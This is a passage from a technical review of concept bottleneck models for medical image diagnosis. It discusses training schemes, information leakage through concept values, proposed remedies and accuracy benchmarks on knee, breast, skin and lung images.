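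In joint training, errors in the diagnosis also adjust the concept predictor. Training will move the "spiculation" value away from what radiologists mean by the word if this improves the diagnosis enough to outweigh a penalty, which λ scales. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary black box with a narrow layer, and as λ grows very large, it approaches the sequential scheme. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the knees. When they tried 0.01, the concept values drifted so far that replacing them with the true ones made the predictions slightly worse. However, they chose 0.01 for the birds, so developers have to tune λ and check the concepts for each task.

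Under both the sequential and the joint scheme, the label predictor can also use extra information in the exact size of the concept values, a problem known as leakage. Knab and colleagues found no scheme that was consistently best in practice.

### When the list of concepts is too short

If cancer also shows up in a texture that isn't on the concept list, a CBM cannot legitimately use it. The most direct remedy is to add unlabeled values to the bottleneck. Sawada and Nakamura published an early model of this type in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022). Its label predictor receives the k named concepts plus additional numbers, which the network can use for whatever helps the diagnosis.

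These unnamed values can easily outweigh the named concepts. Suppose the invented mammogram model had a fourth, unnamed value of 0.8 with a weight of 2.0. It would add 1.6 to the sum, more than any named concept contributes, and raise the probability from 0.66 to 0.90. The radiologist could not dispute this value without knowing what it represents. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a side channel may also carry its own version of a named concept. If it carried spiculation, a radiologist who corrected that concept to 0 would remove only part of its influence.

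Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, tried to keep the extra capacity tied to the named concepts. For each concept, their network computes two vectors from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". A scoring function uses both to calculate p, the probability that the concept is present, and the label predictor receives the mixture

ĉ = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.

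With k concepts and m numbers per vector, the bottleneck holds k × m numbers. If the vectors for spiculation in the invented case were c⁺ = (2, 1) and c⁻ = (−1, 0.5), then p = 0.2 would give the mixture (−0.4, 0.6). When the radiologist sets p to 1, the mixture becomes (2, 1). To prepare the model for such corrections, training replaces randomly chosen probabilities with the true values.

The screen still shows "spiculation 0.2", but the label predictor also receives whatever else the vectors contain. Because the network computes c⁺ and c⁻ separately for each image, two patients with identical concept lists can get different diagnoses, even after a radiologist has confirmed every item. With a linear label predictor, changing spiculation from absent to present changes the output by w·(c⁺ − c⁻), where w is the list of weights for that concept. This effect varies from patient to patient, much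 like the relevance score in a SENN, but the model doesn't display it and no stability penalty keeps it steady.

### Findings that go together

In a basic CBM, correcting one concept doesn't change the others, which wastes information when concepts are related. A mass with spiculation usually has an irregular margin too, and a radiologist who has to correct every related finding by hand may not bother. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz et al., 2024) addresses this by modeling the concept logits with a multivariate normal distribution, which has an average for each concept and a covariance for each pair. The model converts the logits to probabilities, uses those to draw a 0 or 1 for each concept, and passes the results to the label predictor. Zeros and ones leave less room for hidden information than exact decimals do.

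When someone corrects one logit, the expected value of each other logit changes by the size of the correction times the covariance of the two logits divided by the variance of the corrected one. If the radiologist's correction raises the logit for spiculation from −1.4 to 2.9, and this ratio of covariance to variance is 0.3 for irregular margin, the logit for irregular margin rises by about 1.3 and its probability rises from 0.90 to 0.97.

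The covariances can be displayed and checked, which *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts as an advantage over using a separate neural network to update the remaining concepts after each correction. But when a radiologist corrects one concept, the model also changes values she didn't touch. These changes reflect which findings usually occur together in the training data, so for a patient with an unusual combination of findings, correcting one value could make another wrong.

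*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) combines this design with an unlabelled channel. The covariances also link the named concepts to the unnamed values, so correcting spiculation updates any unnamed value correlated with it. This partly answers Koh and colleagues' objection to side channels, at least as far as the learned covariances capture the overlap. However, the unnamed values still affect the diagnosis, and a radiologist can't interpret them.

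### Building a bottleneck without labelling every image

Few hospitals have thousands of images with expert labels for every concept. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou reduce this labeling work by starting from an already trained network. As in TCAV, developers use example images to find a direction for each concept. Each image's position along that direction becomes its value for the concept, and the developers train a simple label predictor on these values. The new model's diagnosis still passes through the concepts, and "post-hoc" means only that developers add the bottleneck after the original network is trained.

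A text encoder can also derive the directions from the concepts' names. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes matrix factorisation, which finds directions without labels that people then name. All of these methods depend on what the original network happened to learn. Koh and colleagues looked for the radiologists' concepts inside a standard network and a SENN, both trained on knee X-rays, and recovered them less accurately than a CBM predicted them.

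Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a hybrid version for incomplete concept lists, with a second predictor that predicts the label directly from the network's internal features. This protects accuracy, but the diagnosis no longer depends only on the concepts. A user would have to know how much the second predictor contributed before judging whether the displayed concepts explain much of the diagnosis.

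Developers can also have a large language model choose the concepts by asking it which visible features distinguish the diseases. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions, then scores how well each feature fits an image. CLIP converts the image and the phrase describing the feature into two vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Two well-known models of this type, LaBo and the label-free CBM, date from 2023.

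This approach loses the link between a concept's value and an expert's judgement. A score for "spiculated margin" reflects an image's resemblance to captions with similar words, which may differ from what a breast radiologist means by the term. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) built a label-free CBM to compare with their own system and found that asking GPT directly for concepts often produced redundant or noisy lists. They also warn that generated lists can omit clinically important features. Some developers add supervision back. VLG-CBM, for example, uses boxes drawn around objects in the images, according to a comparison in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026).

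Even a good list may constrain the model very little. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, identify a "linearity problem" that allows recent CBMs to bypass the bottleneck entirely. A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let a be the image features and suppose the concept scores are a linear function of them, ĉ = Da. If the label predictor is also linear, with weights W, then

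ŷ = W(Da) = (WD)a,

which is just a linear classifier on the original features. If there are at least as many independent concept directions as features, some choice of W will reproduce any such classifier. The names of the concepts make no difference to this, and random words could serve equally well.

*Towards Multi-dimensional Explanation Alignment for Medical Classification* (Hu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) applies automatic labelling to chest and skin images. GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, proposes the concepts. A medical vision-language model compares each concept with every part of an image and labels it present or absent depending on whether the average match passes a threshold. The system then learns logical rules from the concepts, such as "ground-glass opacities and no lobar consolidation means COVID". The rule layer makes its own prediction, but the final diagnosis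 comes from another layer, which combines the concept features with the ordinary image features. Training pushes both predictions towards the correct answer, but no term in the loss makes them agree, so the displayed rule may not be the reason for the diagnosis.

Other concept bottleneck models first learn their concepts, much as a SENN does, but people or language models then name the concepts before anyone uses the model. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts patterns from a trained network, has multimodal language models describe and score them, and rebuilds each image's features from a small selection of these patterns before predicting the label. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) instead generate several sets of concepts that predict about equally well and let an expert pick the most sensible set. They tested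 this on vital signs from hospital records, with a label that was positive when at least two of five measurements crossed a danger threshold. Without concept labels, the method recovered every threshold except the one for blood pressure. On an artificial dataset with seven equally valid sets of concepts, the best versions of the method found six.

### MedCBR: a diagnosis first, then an explanation

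Harmanani and colleagues built MedCBR for breast ultrasound and mammograms. They argue that a radiologist's assessment can reflect subtle cues that no list of findings captures, and that the meaning of a finding can depend on which others appear with it. Radiologists interpret such combinations using BI-RADS, a standard vocabulary and scale of suspicion for breast images, so MedCBR adds the text of the BI-RADS guideline to the predicted concepts. The ultrasound version has 15 concepts, including shadowing behind the mass and five types of margin. The mammogram version has 31, many describing the shape and distribution of calcifications.

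In the first stage, a vision-language model writes reports for training from an image, the concepts an expert marked as present, the diagnosis and the guideline. Given only the image, it had produced fluent text that was often wrong. Adding the guideline improved the style but left factual errors, so the researchers added the expert's concepts too. A radiologist checked all the reports.

In the second stage, a version of CLIP learns from the images and reports by minimising

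λL_CLIP + μL_y + νL_c.

L_CLIP moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own report and away from those of other reports. L_y penalises wrong diagnoses, and L_c penalises wrong concepts. The trained network computes image features h and uses them to predict the diagnosis ŷ = q(h) and the concepts ĉ = g(h) separately.

Lastly, a language model built for step-by-step reasoning writes the explanation. Its prompt contains the diagnosis, the guideline and the concepts with a predicted probability of at least 0.5. The model has to interpret each concept, assess whether it agrees with the diagnosis, choose a BI-RADS category and recommend a follow-up, all "assuming the diagnosis is correct". The printed template also seems to contain a mistake. If the predicted probability of a regular shape is 5%, the prompt lists "irregular shape" with 5% confidence instead of 95%.

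MedCBR uses one network to predict the concepts and the diagnosis side by side, so the diagnosis isn't computed from the concepts. If a radiologist changed spiculation from 0.2 to 1, the reasoning model could write a different explanation, but the probability of cancer would stay the same. Koh and colleagues had discussed this arrangement and excluded it from their definition of a bottleneck because correcting a concept has no effect on the label. Harmanani and colleagues also tried a true bottleneck layer, but it was less accurate.

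The explanation is therefore post-hoc, and the prompt is for a justification of a conclusion already reached. Two of the published mammogram examples show that such a justification can be written for either a correct or an incorrect prediction. In one, the network detected several suspicious concepts but correctly predicted that the mass was benign, and the text explained how the findings could fit a low risk. In the other, the network wrongly predicted cancer although it had detected a regular shape, which favours a benign mass. The text stated that the regular shape did not rule out malignancy and assigned a suspicious BI-RADS category. A radiologist would have trouble telling from the quality of the arguments which diagnosis was right.

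In tests on bird photographs, the reasoning model sometimes flagged attributes that conflicted with a field guide, and in one case it rejected the predicted species. Such a warning could help a clinician, although it doesn't change the network's prediction. Knab and colleagues list other systems in which a language model replaces the label predictor and derives the answer from the concepts. In those systems, correcting a concept can change the diagnosis.

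### A linear predictor that reads something else

*Concept-induced Graph Perception Model for Interpretable Diagnosis* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks closer to a standard CBM because its model ends in a linear label predictor. The network first uses the text of each concept to find the relevant parts of a skin or breast image, and computes a feature vector and a probability for the concept. It then connects the concepts in a graph and calculates two importance weights for each, one from its similarity to neighbouring concepts and one from its place in the whole graph. The linear predictor receives the sum of these two weights, and the model uses the concept probabilities only for display and in the training loss.

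One term in the loss pulls the importance weights towards the concept probabilities, but the weights can't match the probabilities in general. Each of the two calculations ends with a softmax, a function that makes its outputs add up to 1, so the combined weights always add up to 2. If a mole clearly shows five of the seven features on a dermatologist's checklist, its probabilities should add up to about 5. Its weights would still add up to 2, as would those of a mole with none of the features. The weights express how important the concepts are relative to one another, not whether they are present.

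Corrections in this model also change the weights. In one example, Zhao and colleagues raised the weight of "atypical pigment network", and the diagnosis changed from melanoma to a harmless mole. The new diagnosis was correct, but dermatologists consider an atypical pigment network a sign of melanoma.

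## What theory says a concept bottleneck can guarantee

In a concept bottleneck model, the image can affect the diagnosis only through the concept values. This does not guarantee that the concepts explain the diagnosis, because each value is a decimal number, which can carry more information than whether the named concept is present.

In a group of women who all have a spiculated mass, an invented mammogram model outputs "spiculation 0.95" for the older women and 0.75 for the younger ones. A radiologist reads both as "present", and both count as correct if developers measure concept accuracy with a cut-off of 0.5. But the label predictor can recover the age group from the number. Suppose 90% of the older women and 30% of the younger ones have cancer. With a weight of 15.2 on spiculation and a constant of −12.25, the label predictor's sums are 2.19 and −0.85, which correspond to probabilities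 of 0.90 and 0.30. The model is using age, although the screen shows only spiculation. If a radiologist confirms the finding in a younger woman by setting it to 1, her probability rises from 0.30 to 0.95.

This is leakage: the concept values contain information beyond what their names say, and the label predictor can use it.

### Measuring what leaks

We can measure leakage with information theory. The entropy of the diagnosis, H(Y), is how uncertain we are about it before we learn anything, in bits. The mutual information between two quantities, I(A; B), is how much learning one reduces our uncertainty about the other, on average.

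If the two age groups are equally large, 60% of the women have cancer, and the entropy of the diagnosis is 0.971 bits. An expert would label spiculation "present" for every woman in both groups, so learning the label doesn't reduce the entropy. Learning the model's value reduces it to 0.675 bits, so 0.296 bits have leaked.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage in this way, as what the predicted concepts Ĉ reveal about the label once the true concepts C are known:

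I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

One way to estimate leakage is to train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then compare their errors. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates generally rose and fell as expected, but a few were negative, which true leakage cannot be. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead uses the model's own concept predictions, rounded to 0 or 1, as the baseline, so it measures the information that rounding would discard.

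Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced two scores that can be calculated for individual concepts. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares how much the predicted and the true concept reveal about the label:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

For the women in the example it is 0.296/0.971, or about 0.30. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts, asking how much more two predicted values reveal about each other than the true labels do:

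ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and developers average them over all concepts or pairs.

Accuracy alone can't reveal leakage, as two models trained by Parisini and colleagues show. Both models predicted every concept and every label correctly on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should have changed nothing, one model stayed perfect and the other's accuracy fell to about 33%. The leakage scores ranked the two correctly. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest on the only medical images, photographs of skin lesions with annotations collected by Chanda and colleagues.

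A model can have a low CTL without relying on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary CBM and 0.002 for an energy-based variant, but the variant scored lower because it predicts the label from the image instead of the concepts. CTL is also a difference, so a model that recognises spiculation badly and encodes age well could score zero.

### What makes a model leak

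Parisini and colleagues used the scores to find out which design choices cause leakage, and weak concept supervision was one of them. Raising λ, the weight on concept errors in joint training, reduced leakage but never eliminated it. At very high values of λ, the models sometimes failed to learn the diagnosis or began to leak more again. The format of the concepts also mattered. Logits leaked more than probabilities because an unbounded number can hold more information beyond whether a yes-or-no property is present.

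Missing concepts also cause leakage. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts. If the training data contain any trace of spread, the model can learn to encode it in the value for tumour grade, and a doctor who then corrects the grade will unknowingly change the model's estimate of spread as well. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

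The last cause is a problem for readable models because a linear label predictor can't represent a rule in which two findings mean something different together than they do separately. Training can get around this by distorting the concept values until a weighted sum gives the right answer. Leakage was higher in seven of nine comparisons when the true rule was too complicated for the linear predictor. Using a linear predictor so that a hospital can inspect its table of weights may therefore produce concept values that no longer match their names in the table.

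Concept embedding models leak by design, because their label predictor reads a mixture of two vectors for each concept instead of the displayed probability. Parisini and colleagues found that these models predicted labels more accurately when the vectors contained more information about the label, while concept accuracy had no clear effect on label accuracy. Stronger concept supervision, which reduces leakage in ordinary CBMs, made each vector more informative about the other concepts. On two datasets, though not on the skin images, they found what they call alignment leakage. These models are trained with corrections to their concepts, and they can learn to put more information about the label into whichever vector matches the true state of the concept. A correction then improves the prediction partly because it selects the vector with more of this information, so improvement after corrections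 is not evidence that the model uses the concept as a clinician would. Parisini and colleagues conclude that the design may be unsuitable for high-risk uses.

### Sufficient but not minimal

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it contains everything needed to tell whether the concept is present, and minimal if it contains nothing else. The concept loss rewards only sufficiency. In the worst case, the representation of "spiculation" could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss, as long as spiculation could be predicted from it.

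The most striking test uses photographs of objects. The label is the object's shape, and the concepts are other properties that give very little information about shape. Models that could use only the concepts got about 24% of the shapes right. An ordinary CBM got 99.9% right and also predicted every concept correctly, so its explanations would have looked flawless even though they had almost nothing to do with its answers.

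Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a third term to the loss. It penalises I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that Zⱼ, the internal number for concept j, still carries about the image X once the concept is known. In practice, the term is the squared distance between Zⱼ and a fixed target. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the expert marked it as present and −3 if not. Random noise added to Zⱼ makes small deviations from the target hard to exploit. The numbers for the older and younger women with spiculated masses would both be pulled towards 3. Corrections are also simpler, because a user enters 3 or −3 instead of the percentiles that Koh and colleagues admitted were arbitrary.

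At the strongest setting, the penalty removed all measurable leakage on the object photographs, and accuracy on shape fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. On bird photographs with an incomplete list of attributes, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5% and some leakage remained. Concept accuracy on the birds hardly changed (96.3% against 95.8%), so a user could not have detected the difference from it.

An older remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the label predictor. Almudévar and colleagues credit these "hard" concept bottleneck models to Havasi and colleagues (2022). Rounding turns both 0.95 and 0.75 into 1, which removes the age signal. It also removes the model's uncertainty, since a borderline 0.51 becomes 1 too. Stochastic concept bottleneck models, which pass zeros and ones to the label predictor, got 24.2% of the shapes right.

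It is less clear whether rounding stops leakage completely. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work by Mahinpei and colleagues in which hard concepts still leaked information, though less. The concept predictor's mistakes could be one source. If it wrongly reports spiculation mostly in older women, a label predictor trained on those reports can learn to use the pattern. Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage, but they mean models whose label predictor was trained separately on the experts' labels rather than on the concept predictor's outputs.

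*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a blunter check for leakage. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels were unrelated to the image or the diagnosis, and retrained the models. A model that predicts only from what its concepts mean should then do little better than guessing, so accuracy well above that level suggests leakage.

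### What an incomplete list must cost

A concept list is complete if, once the concepts are known, the image reveals nothing more about the diagnosis: I(Y; X | C) = 0. When the list is incomplete, a short derivation shows what a leak-free model has to give up:

H(Y | Ĉ) ≥ H(Y | Ĉ, C) = H(Y | C) = H(Y | X, C) + I(Y; X | C).

The first step holds because extra information can't increase uncertainty on average. The next follows from the definition of no leakage, and the last from the definition of mutual information. A leak-free model therefore has at least I(Y; X | C) more uncertainty about Y than the best possible model with access to both the image and the concepts. This minimum depends only on the list of concepts, so a better network or training method can't reduce it.

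A leak-free model with no concept for age has to give every woman with a spiculated mass a 60% probability of cancer. It predicts cancer for all of them and is right 60% of the time. The leaky model predicts cancer for the older women and no cancer for the younger ones, and is right 80% of the time. Preventing leakage doesn't always reduce accuracy. If 55% of the younger women had cancer, both models would predict cancer for everyone and be right equally often, but the leak-free model's probabilities would still be less informative.

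Parisini and colleagues measured how much accuracy a skin-lesion classifier loses when concepts are missing. With dermatologists' annotations for all 18 concepts, the classifier separated benign from malignant lesions with 99.9% accuracy. Without eight of the concepts, its accuracy was 84.0%. Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate can therefore hold for a leak-free CBM only if its concept list is close to complete. Developers can check whether the list is complete enough before they build the CBM, by training flexible classifiers on the true concepts. If none of these classifiers is accurate enough and nobody can supply more concepts, Parisini and colleagues advise concluding that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model.

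### The defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) accepts this trade-off but draws the opposite conclusion, that leakage should be controlled rather than eliminated. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need. Lists generated by language models don't solve the problem, since CBMs that use them still tend to be less accurate than black boxes. Unless people will accept a large loss of accuracy, the label predictor needs access to information that the concepts lack.

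Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, which require each concept's representation to split into a part that a correction changes and a residual part, R. The first condition, sufficiency, is that the residuals should hold all the label information that the concepts lack, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Almudévar and colleagues use the same word for information about a concept rather than the label. The second, localisation, is that whatever a concept contributes to the diagnosis should sit in the part that a correction changes. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term for the model's error when all its concepts are replaced with their true values. Under idealised assumptions, minimising this term is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. The argument for localisation is only a conjecture that training tends to find simple solutions and that using the corrected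 value is simpler than storing the same information a second time.

The main experiment used bird photographs with 22 of the usual 112 concepts. One model had 500 additional unnamed values and the new loss term. The other was an independently trained CBM with very little leakage.

| | Leaky model | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Quality of concept predictions (area under the ROC curve) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

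The leaky model also responded better to corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as when two independent CBMs were trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the new loss term, only 2.0 were the same. Results on other images, of animals, scenes and everyday objects, also showed that the term can make leaky models respond well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the usual measures don't show well-trained leaky models to be less interpretable, and that the claim can't be tested until critics specify a measure. Partial explanations are still useful, and experts often explain their own judgements only in part, so if both models' explanations are partial, there is a case for choosing the more accurate model.

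If a clinician reads the concept list as the whole reason for a prediction, two patients with the same displayed findings should get the same prediction. Checking whether they do is the kind of measure Espinosa Zarlenga asks for. A hard CBM passes, because its prediction depends only on the list. An incomplete list doesn't fully explain the disease, but it does fully explain a non-leaky model's prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga conflates the two in saying that even non-leaky models can't fully explain their predictions when the list is incomplete. In the leaky model, the list fully explains neither, and none of the measures in the experiment would reveal this. The comparison of weights shows that the same named concepts rank highest in both models, but it doesn't measure how much the 500 unnamed values add to a particular prediction.

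The difference matters when the clinician combines the prediction with what she already knows. Suppose the screen shows "spiculation: present" and a probability of 0.90 for an older woman. If the clinician believes the prediction is based only on the mass, she may reasonably raise her estimate because of the patient's age. But the prediction already reflects age, so she counts it twice. Her adjustment would be correct if the model had no leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga's case is therefore much stronger for a display labeled as a partial explanation. When the label predictor is linear and the unnamed values are separate from the concepts, the software could add up the unnamed values' contributions and show the total on its own line, such as "other image features: +1.6". Concept embedding models don't allow this separation. All of the experiments used measurements made by software, and no clinicians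 took part.

Later work has also weakened the idea that the two conditions make leakage benign. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that the conditions don't guarantee that correcting a concept helps. In its counterexamples, localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly, yet correcting a wrong concept increases the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount. This can happen because the label predictor can learn to rely on particular combinations of concept values and unnamed values. For instance, a model may often miss spiculation in dense breasts and compensate with an unnamed value that raises the predicted risk there. When a radiologist corrects spiculation to "present", the compensation remains and the predicted risk is too high.

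In their experiments on birds, such harm was more common when the concept list was less complete. Training with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term made it safe, on average, to correct every concept. But 91.2% of the sampled correction sequences passed through a stage where the average error was higher than with no corrections, though usually only slightly. A clinician who corrects two findings and moves on could stop at such a stage.

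### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Even with a complete list of concepts, a network may not learn the intended ones or combine them as intended. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study this with a simple task in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. A network takes two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. The intended concepts are the digits, but a network that detects only whether each digit is odd or even will be just as accurate. With digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 such shortcuts if the researchers supply the rule for combining the concepts, and about 100,000 if the network also has to learn the rule.

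Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task allows no shortcuts of this kind, every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts and the intended rule, up to renaming. The theorem assumes that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that spreading probability across concept values gives the model no advantage. Medical images will often violate the first two assumptions, since a finding can be hidden or ambiguous and patients with the same findings can have different diseases.

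In this theory, labelling every concept fixes what the concept values mean, but the label predictor can still learn the wrong rule when concepts occur together in the training data. In one experiment, the training pairs never had an even digit followed by an odd one. A network with every digit labelled scored 0.97 out of 1 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.40 on the missing kind. Its score on the missing kind rose to 0.97 only when the researchers also trained the label predictor directly on true digits and their answers. Similarly, if spiculation and an irregular margin nearly always occur together, a label predictor can rely entirely on either one, and the training data will not be enough to tell which is right.

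Self-explaining neural networks (SENNs) with learned concepts are even less constrained to give those concepts their intended meaning. Bortolotti and colleagues' SENN scored 0.99 on the odd-or-even task, but its concepts scored only 0.49 against the digits, even with the best matching they could find.

The stability condition on SENNs doesn't close this gap, because it doesn't constrain what a concept value measures. It lets a reader trust that a slightly higher value would have about the effect on the prediction that its relevance score indicates.

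A little algebra makes this plain. Take a SENN that adds up its contributions, f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x), and scramble its concepts with any invertible matrix M, so that h′ = Mh. If the relevance scores change to θ′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀθ, then

θ′ᵀh′ = θᵀM⁻¹Mh = θᵀh,

and every prediction stays the same. The Jacobian becomes MJ, so θ′ᵀMJ = θᵀJ, and the stability penalty ‖∇f − θᵀJ‖ doesn't change either.

Suppose one concept measures irregular margin and has the value 0.9 and relevance 2.0, and another measures age and has the value 0.2 and relevance −1.0. The total is 1.6. A second network could use the sum and difference of these values, 1.1 and 0.7, as its concepts, with relevance scores of 0.5 and 1.5. The total is again 1.6, and the explanation is exactly as stable, but neither concept corresponds to anything a doctor would recognise. The decoder could recover the original values from the sum and difference,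 so the reconstruction loss wouldn't penalise the change. Only the pressure to keep most concept values near zero might favour one version, and it wouldn't necessarily favour the one a doctor can read. The leakage scores can't help, because they compare each predicted concept with a true one, and a concept that nobody named has no true value.

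## Accuracy benchmarks: what predicting through concepts costs

An incomplete list of concepts can make a leak-free model less accurate, but only experiments can measure the loss on real images. Researchers usually train a concept model and an unrestricted network, which can use anything in the image, on the same cases, then compare their accuracy on new ones.

The comparison is fair only if the models differ in nothing but the concepts. The backbone, the image network that turns pixels into features, has a large effect on accuracy. On breast ultrasound, Harmanani and colleagues measured an AUROC of 93.5% for an unrestricted CLIP network, 91.8% for the same network with a concept bottleneck, and 84.8% for a CBM of the original design. The bottleneck itself lowered AUROC by 1.7 points, and the other 7.0 points were lost to the original design's weaker backbone, which lacked CLIP's pretraining.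 Tuning can also skew the comparison, since a team that invents a concept model has good reason to work harder on it than on the baseline.

Concept labels also make the comparison unfair, though less obviously, because the concept model learns from thousands of expert judgements that the unrestricted network is usually trained without. A better baseline predicts the concepts and the diagnosis side by side from shared features, so it trains on the same information but has no bottleneck.

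### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues ran all of these models in 2020. The knee column gives the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true grades on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Knee X-rays: error in grade | Birds: species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% |
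| Unrestricted network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Unrestricted network, also trained on concept labels | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the knee data, the sequential and joint models beat the unrestricted network by 0.023 of a grade, a tiny lead but larger than the variation between training runs. Most of that lead disappears when they are compared with the network that also learned from the concept labels, and the remainder is within that variation. The radiologists' extra labels probably account for most of the improvement, and making the prediction from only ten numbers did not reduce accuracy.

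On the bird task, every bottleneck model did worse than the unrestricted network. The joint model came closest, but its training can adjust the concepts to help predict the label. When Koh and colleagues gave its label predictor probabilities instead of logits, the error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that probabilities make training harder. Logits also leak more information than probabilities, so leakage may explain some of the joint model's accuracy.

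Differences between the two tasks probably explain the results. Radiologists assign the knee grade by looking at these features, so the list of concepts is close to complete by definition. A small error in one feature also shifts the predicted grade only a little. A bird's 112 attributes should come close to identifying its species, but only if the network gets them right. An average concept error of 3.4% means almost four wrong attributes per photograph, and similar species may differ in only a few.

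Koh and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which a bottleneck helps. Suppose the concepts depend linearly on d input numbers, the label depends linearly on k concepts, and both relationships contain random noise, with variances σ_C² for the concepts and σ_Y² for the label. Excess error is the error beyond what the best possible model would make. With very many training cases,

excess error of the independent CBM / excess error of the unrestricted model ≤ [(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

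With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is 0.1, so the bottleneck removes at least 90% of the excess error. With σ_Y² = 0.1 and σ_C² = 1, the bound is 0.91, so the guaranteed reduction is only 9%. Clean concept labels and a noisy diagnosis therefore favour a CBM. This assumes that the list of concepts is complete.

### Comparisons on medical images

The cleanest medical comparison comes from breast imaging, where Harmanani and colleagues tested the same backbone with and without a strict bottleneck, using diagnoses based on laboratory examination of tissue. The bottleneck lowered AUROC by 1.7 points on ultrasound and 0.6 on mammograms, though balanced accuracy on mammograms was slightly higher with it (75.8% against 75.5%). Scores varied by 0.9 to 2.5 points between repeated runs, so neither loss is clearly larger than chance variation. On bird photographs, however,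 adding the bottleneck reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 67.0%. Mistakes in the concepts seem to matter far less when sorting masses into benign and malignant than when telling 200 species apart.

MedCBR itself scored higher than the plain CLIP network on both kinds of breast image. Since its diagnosis bypasses the concepts, this shows that training on concepts and written reports improves the image features, but leaves open whether predicting through concepts lowers accuracy.

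For lung nodules, the measured effect of predicting through concepts on accuracy depends on the baseline. Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification*, built a network for CT scans that adds a score from eight concepts to a score from ordinary image features. They compared several variants on 162 validation nodules. A variant that used only the concepts reached an AUROC of 94.4%. This was 0.9 points below a variant that used only the image features but apparently still learned from the concept labels (95.3%), and 3.7 points above a network trained without the concept labels (90.6%). The 0.9-point loss is the better estimate of how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy.

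Even a 0.9-point difference can matter at the threshold a hospital would use. When Ali and colleagues set each variant to detect 44 of the 48 malignant nodules, the variant with image features correctly classified 104 of the 114 benign nodules, while the concept-only variant correctly classified 92 and so produced twelve more false alarms. But each variant was trained only once, and results on so few nodules are unstable. For example, when the researchers put a different type of image network into the full model, AUROC fell slightly on the validation nodules but rose from 94.4% to 97.9% on a separate set of 158.

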